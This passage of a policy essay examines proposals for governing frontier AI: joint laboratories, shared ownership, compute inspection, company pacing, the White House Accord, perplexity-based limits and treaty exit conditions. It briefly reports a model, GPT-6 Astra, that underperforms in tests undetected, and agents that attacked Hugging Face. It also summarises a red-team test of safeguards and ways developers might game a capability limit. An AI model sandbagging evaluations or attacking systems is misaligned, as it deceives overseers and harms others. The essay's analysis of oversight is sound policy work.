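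Cryptography offers a partial defence. Members could encrypt the weights so that nobody could load the model without keys from, say, five of eight governments. A host that seized the building would then have the computers but no working model, unless the model was already running. Members could also spread the computers over several countries, but this would slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took about twice as long to train this way. Brundage wants a system in which nobody can remove the weights without a visible series of decisions by many people. Such a system would not stop a determined host, but it would warn everyone else, which is what the American planners of 1946 wanted from international ownership of atomic plants.

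### Laboratory or inspectors first?

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI regard an international laboratory as a distraction. They think the main obstacle to safety is a lack of political will and enforcement, which more research won't fix. In their view, the kind of laboratory that politicians might fund, a public competitor that starts well behind, would do little to make AI safer. A merger of all the leading developers during a pause would do much more, but they see almost no chance of one. They want governments to agree on red lines now and then create an agency to inspect for violations. Countries followed a similar order to protect the ozone layer. They signed a general agreement in 1985 and set specific limits on chemicals in the Montreal Protocol two years later.

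Hausenloy and colleagues cite the same protocol as a precedent for MAGIC. The protocol is a better precedent for red lines, because governments banned a harmful product and let companies develop substitutes, rather than putting the chemical industry into one international laboratory.

Governments could have both a laboratory and inspectors. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a plan in which only countries that accepted verified rules could import large numbers of chips, and an inspection agency would supervise the release of the joint laboratory's models. But diplomats have limited time, so it matters which they work on first. MAGIC could not enforce its monopoly until somebody could detect illegal training runs, so even its supporters need inspectors first.

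The objection is weaker against a laboratory for safety research. Inspectors will need tools that nobody has finished, such as the neutral computer for checking training runs. A modest joint laboratory would be a good place to develop them, and it could start before governments agree on any red lines.

### How far the European Union has got

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a European CERN for AI, and the Commission has compared its own AI infrastructure to CERN. In September 2026, Koukoulopoulos reported that the EU had a network of AI Factories, which provide computing power to start-ups and researchers, and was developing RAISE, a programme for AI in science. It had also invited bids to build up to seven AI Gigafactories, which are much larger data centres. The EU and its governments would contribute up to €10 billion and expected this to attract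 at least €20 billion more.

The €30 billion total is close to the estimate for the whole European laboratory. But seven gigafactories would get only about €4.3 billion each, and the money would pay for computing, without a common research programme. The AI Factories are even smaller. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the most that one of them could spend on computing would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, when companies such as OpenAI were already building clusters of more than 100,000.

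*The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary on the news site Science Business, argues that these initiatives fall far short of the original CERN, whose founders agreed by treaty to pool their resources. The Centre for Future Generations also wants a more ambitious plan from the Commission, with several levels of security and a better way for members to share the benefits.

Others would look beyond the EU. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that would pool their computing, staff and data. The Paris Peace Forum, which also published the report, lists among the report's main findings that these countries could feasibly develop competitive frontier models. The report's precedents include CERN and Airbus. Airbus is the closer parallel because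 it had to compete for sales with a strong American company. European governments founded it in 1970 and supported it for decades, and in 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time.

The EU's gigafactories could eventually supply a European laboratory with computing power. But by the autumn of 2026, the EU's programmes had not created a laboratory with its own staff and mission, or given any group of governments joint control over a frontier model.

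## Can control be shared while companies do the building?

Governments could share control of AI laboratories while companies continue to run them. They could buy shares, send inspectors, agree on common standards with the companies, or ban the most dangerous work by treaty. These arrangements differ in who can say no to a developer, but all depend on somebody noticing when a developer breaks the rules.

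### Buying shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that people and governments everywhere should be able to invest in the companies that build general AI. In one version, a single American company leads the field, and investors from any one country can own up to perhaps 20% of it. The US government could still block a dangerous product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Some of the data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the US broke its promises. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

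Bostrom thinks property rights are sturdier than any new institution governments might hastily create for AI. Powerful people around the world would own part of the company and want to protect it. Rival states would also have less reason to race, since they would lose less by coming second. If shared ownership lowered enmity from 1 to 0.8 in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a capability gap of 0.3 could raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.375, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to about 63%. This gain is modest, and Bostrom expects shares to make rival projects only slightly less urgent.

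The company could sell shares that earn the same profits but carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's example, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. The company might reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and give class C shares to its founders and other key parties.

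Suppose AGI Corp is worth $1 trillion and pays its shareholders $50 billion a year. Of its shares, 90% are class A, 9% class B and 1% class C. A country of 2 million people invests $1 billion, which buys 0.1% of the company. Stakes of this size are for sale. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it floated on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

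| What the country buys | Income per year | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | $50 million | 0.0085% |
| Class B shares | $50 million | 0.085% |
| Class C shares | $50 million | 8.5% |

The income comes to $25 a person. If general AI multiplied the company's payments by twenty, it would be $500 a person, which would matter a great deal in a poor country. The country's votes would have very little effect unless it could get class C shares at the ordinary price, which is unlikely, because the owners of class C would have 85% of the votes with 1% of the money. Even if the country bought the full 20% in class A shares, it would have less than 2% of the votes.

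Votes in a company also give less control than they seem to. Shareholders elect the directors, but they usually can't order a company to stop training a model. Bostrom lists other ways foreign governments could influence AGI Corp, most of which don't require shares. They could regulate its products at home, use diplomacy, rely on international agreements, or sue in American courts if the company had a legal public mission and neglected it. The host government would still make the final decisions on safety and exports. A foreign government that owned 20% of Anthropic would have lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else when Washington cut it off in June. Bostrom adds that American officials can already block foreign investments in defence companies, or limit foreign investors' votes and access to information.

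Accountants and courts would be fairly good at discovering whether AGI Corp had cheated its shareholders, but much worse at discovering whether it had trained a model recklessly, since a financial audit doesn't test for that. If the host government seized the company, everyone would notice, but the foreign owners might be unable to do anything about it.

Another objection is that shares go to people with money. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse, because a nationalised American project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He puts the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership and 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally. His argument is reasonable for income but weaker for control, because class C shares would make votes far more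 unequal than share ownership is now.

### Inspectors for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee projects above some threshold of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, restrict how developers used them and require audits. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that they wanted people to set the limits on such systems democratically. They did not want similar rules for much weaker AI. OpenAI was vaguer in April 2026, when Altman expected it to work with international agencies only for some periods.

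IAEA inspectors measure the nuclear material a state declares, install seals and cameras, and return to check that nothing is missing. If they find a violation, the agency's board of 35 states can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't punish anyone. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and its extent became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Many states have since given the agency wider access.

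Inspectors could check compute in a similar way, because only a few companies make advanced chips and a large data centre is hard to hide. The rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days, while 100 would take about eight years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small clusters and focus on a few hundred large ones.

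At a declared site, inspectors could count the chips and check that the building met security standards. With the methods Shavit proposed, they might also confirm that a training run had stayed under a limit. They would have more trouble with undeclared chips, such as those smuggled into China. They would also need to test the models themselves, since two training runs of the same size can produce models with very different abilities.

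The biggest weakness of the comparison is that the IAEA doesn't have to inspect the most powerful states' military sites, while an AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, the countries with the most to hide. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty exempts the military sites of the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency might also arrive late. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but the treaty, which made inspections compulsory for most states, came into force only in 1970. Bostrom thinks an equivalent for AI could take years or decades, and might still struggle with enforcement and technical skill.

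A national regulator would be quicker, but it wouldn't give other countries a say. Anthropic's June framework is aimed mainly at the US government and borrows from aviation, where regulators approve an aircraft before anyone can sell it. Under it, an agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model, and developers would have to report serious security incidents to the agency within 15 days. The rules would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending, so most start-ups would be exempt.

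### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on 12 September that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that agents built with OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage if they didn't follow their developers' intentions. He thought companies could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two and spent it on alignment.

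Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would embed outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, without letting China overtake them. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also supported Amodei but doubted that research would slow. He thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead.

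Embedded evaluators could see things that outside testers cannot. If a company says it reviews every task it uses to train a model, for example, an embedded evaluator could check the records. This access is especially useful now that GPT-6 Astra can underperform in tests without being detected, because evaluators can examine how the company trained a model as well as how the model behaves afterwards.

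Under the voluntary plan, though, evaluators can report a problem but can't stop anything. Amodei has since compared them to bank supervisors. The Federal Reserve's examiners found serious faults at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in March 2023, but by the Fed's own account, they did too little to make the bank fix them. An evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI would have less power than those examiners did.

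Companies might also break the law by agreeing to slow down together. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a shared limit on new models could be seen as such an agreement. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

### The White House Accord

The government offered some support on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. In a post quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman said the companies also agreed to develop standards and best practices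 for safety.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If an auditor found that a company had ignored its own controls, the company would decide what to do about it. Other governments have no role in the Accord. But its signatories include most of the leading American developers, so they could use it to agree on common limits if they wanted to.

### OpenAI's yardstick

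Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested how to measure such limits on 22 November. He proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a test text has *N* tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N_. The log-perplexity is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N_)/*N*,

and the perplexity is e^*L*. A model that always had to choose between ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10. Lower scores are better.

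OpenAI published its scores on a sample of its own code kept out of training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI associates with those scores. The percentages below give the typical probability (the geometric mean) for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
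|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Expects major new abilities but doesn't know which |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit for their models' intelligence scores and not exceed it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. That might require, for example, a replacement for reading a model's chain of thought. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he expects AI to speed up advances in training as soon as 2027, perhaps faster than monitoring can improve.

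A common score would be useful because a company could check it before giving a new model any dangerous work, but it would be easy to get round. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, not what developers add later with reinforcement learning. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly three years of progress.

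Scores are also hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledges, because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, outsiders can't check the published numbers because the test text is OpenAI's private code. Still, companies can apparently share a test if they want to. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026), a repost of a Japanese news report, gives a score of 0.819 for a Microsoft model on the same text.

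An inspector would have to guard against companies that wanted to look less capable than they were. A developer could submit an older model for testing, or stop the first stage of training just short of the limit and put the saved compute into the second. Embedded evaluators could probably catch the use of an older model. Moving compute to the second stage wouldn't break the rule unless the rule included other measurements, as Pachocki intends.

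### Who would decide how smart AI may become?

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman turned this into a broader proposal. Developers would accept limits on how capable superintelligence could become relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people no longer understood it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up control of humanity's future.

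This is a striking thing for the company to say, and it gave up an advantage by publishing its scores, since competitors can now see how far ahead it is. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

They do say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Altman called this "a very deep question" in a post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But the proposal includes no vote, legislature or international body through which society could decide, and Diario TI notes that it gives governments no specific role. The companies would agree on the first threshold among themselves, probably using OpenAI's own metric, and each would presumably judge its own safeguards until someone appointed a checker. OpenAI has said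 three times since 2023 that the public should set the limits of AI, but it has not given the public a way to do so.

Perplexity doesn't fit the question very well either, because it compares models with one another, not with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and colleagues, 2022) found that people predicted text worse than even fairly small models of the time, so by this measure AI passed us years ago. To set a limit relative to people, somebody would have to make the partly political choice of which human abilities count.

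Altman may well mean what he says about society. If so, OpenAI could name a body whose refusal it would accept.

### Amodei asks for a law

A few hours earlier, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, had answered some of the questions that OpenAI left open. He wants Congress to make compliance compulsory, because a single company that refused to cooperate could endanger everyone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles:

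- Developers would assess a model's risks when they begin training it and when they first use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except through work on safety. A regulator could extend the wait.
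- Regulators could stop a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no figures for them. States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm.

The waiting period is the most unusual of these. Suppose a company builds a new generation of models every six months, and each new model immediately starts work on the next. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about nine months at most, since the previous model could keep helping. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That would add very little to the cycle. Evaluators could tell from computer logs which model had done which work, but they would find it harder to decide whether the work was really about safety, because the same research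 often makes models more capable.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it improved security and alignment. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and is moving over 100 more. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Smaller experiments continued, and Anthropic released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month as the essay (*Страх от загуба на контрол*).

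### Companies that write their own rules

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and thinks the public should stop trusting Amodei with so much power. When Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares, and a slower race suits the company in front.

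The charge is fair against voluntary limits, which the companies can choose to suit themselves and drop when they become expensive. It is weaker against Amodei's law, under which a regulator could stop Anthropic too. Legislators should still be wary of copying a text drafted by the party with the most at stake. They could, for example, let the regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry, so that no evaluator depends on the goodwill of the company it inspects.

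Amodei hopes that good practices will spread because employees and customers reward them. The blogger thezvi, who also criticised OpenAI's metric, doubts that Anthropic's example is doing much good. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence, and that its own safety standards are still far too low.

### Limits by treaty

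Campaigners for a ban think companies and regulators will always set limits just high enough to allow the next product. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and Pachocki himself says that OpenAI can't predict which abilities will appear at the next level. The campaigners argue that if developers find out a model is too dangerous only after training it, governments should forbid the attempt until somebody can show it is safe. With a ban, governments also wouldn't have to decide exactly how much smarter than people a machine should be.

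Most proposals for a treaty nonetheless allow for it to end, since AI could also do a great deal of good. Finke (2026) asks when the limits should loosen in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He imagines that China and NATO members agree to cap the compute used to train a model, while a few weaker states stay out. He surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none listed specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. Their exit terms mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave early.

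Finke judges seven approaches by four standards. A condition should track the real danger (accuracy), make it hard to dispute whether states have met it (verifiability), let states keep control of their own affairs (sovereignty), and have a record of working in earlier treaties (precedent). He thinks accuracy matters most, followed by sovereignty.

| When the limit loosens | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
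|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, unless all members agree | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When extraordinary events lead a state to withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Once a global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| When safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
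| On conditions that a new body works out later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Readiness does best on accuracy, but Finke admits that nobody knows how to measure it. He describes an experiment in which recruited testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none found a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people found one within five days. A council of experts that had loosened the treaty after the first test would have been wrong.

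The rating for incidents seems generous. Finke himself says a quiet period under the limits is weak evidence about what would happen without them. A state or company could also cause incidents on purpose to keep the limits in place.

He recommends a combination. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving notice. The notice period would be four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the other members would have some time to respond if a state outside the treaty was catching up.

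Better algorithms would steadily weaken a compute cap left unchanged for five years, as they would MAGIC's limit on training runs. The treaty would therefore need a way to lower the cap as well as raise it. The expiry date also favours the least cautious members, who could end the limits by refusing to agree on anything.

Inspectors would look for cheating much as they would under an AI version of the IAEA, but they could do little about what they found. Finke assumes that a great power that broke the treaty would mainly damage its reputation. A stronger design would give members keys to one another's AI data centres, so that any of them could halt training everywhere, but the technology for this isn't ready. States have also left arms treaties that no longer suited them. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, and the United States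 withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Under the Paris climate agreement, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their latest plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

### Speed, legitimacy and feasibility

| | Speed | Legitimacy | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ownership | Immediate for listed companies | Low, because votes follow money | High for income, low for control |
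| International inspection | Years | Fairly high if the inspectors are independent and the strongest states accept them too | Low until Washington and Beijing open their data centres |
| Pacing by companies | Weeks | Low while companies choose the limits | High while the limits are cheap |
| Treaty limits | Years, after governments agree to negotiate | Potentially the highest | Lowest at present |

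The quickest arrangements give the least control to people outside the companies. The decision to delay a training run was Anthropic's alone, so it needed nobody's permission and nobody could have forced it to delay. A law like Amodei's would be more democratic within the United States, but a farmer in Kenya would have no vote on it. A treaty could include Kenya, though a deal between the strongest states might not.

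Trump is the most immediate obstacle to anything compulsory. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His opposition to "globalist regulation" makes an inspection agency or a treaty less likely, but not necessarily private shareholdings or the Accord, which he signed. He has also endorsed talks with Beijing, so he may accept a narrow agreement with China that he would refuse from the UN.

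China has objected too. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The complaint is partly justified, since Amodei wants to slow down and keep the chip controls, which would preserve the American lead. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty promised help with nuclear power to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. Beijing would probably want something similar before it accepted inspectors, perhaps more chips for uses that both sides can check. Washington would find that very hard to offer while it believes chips are its main advantage.

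An American law may be more likely to pass than it was in September, because the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. They would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. A treaty would need a president willing to negotiate it and the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.
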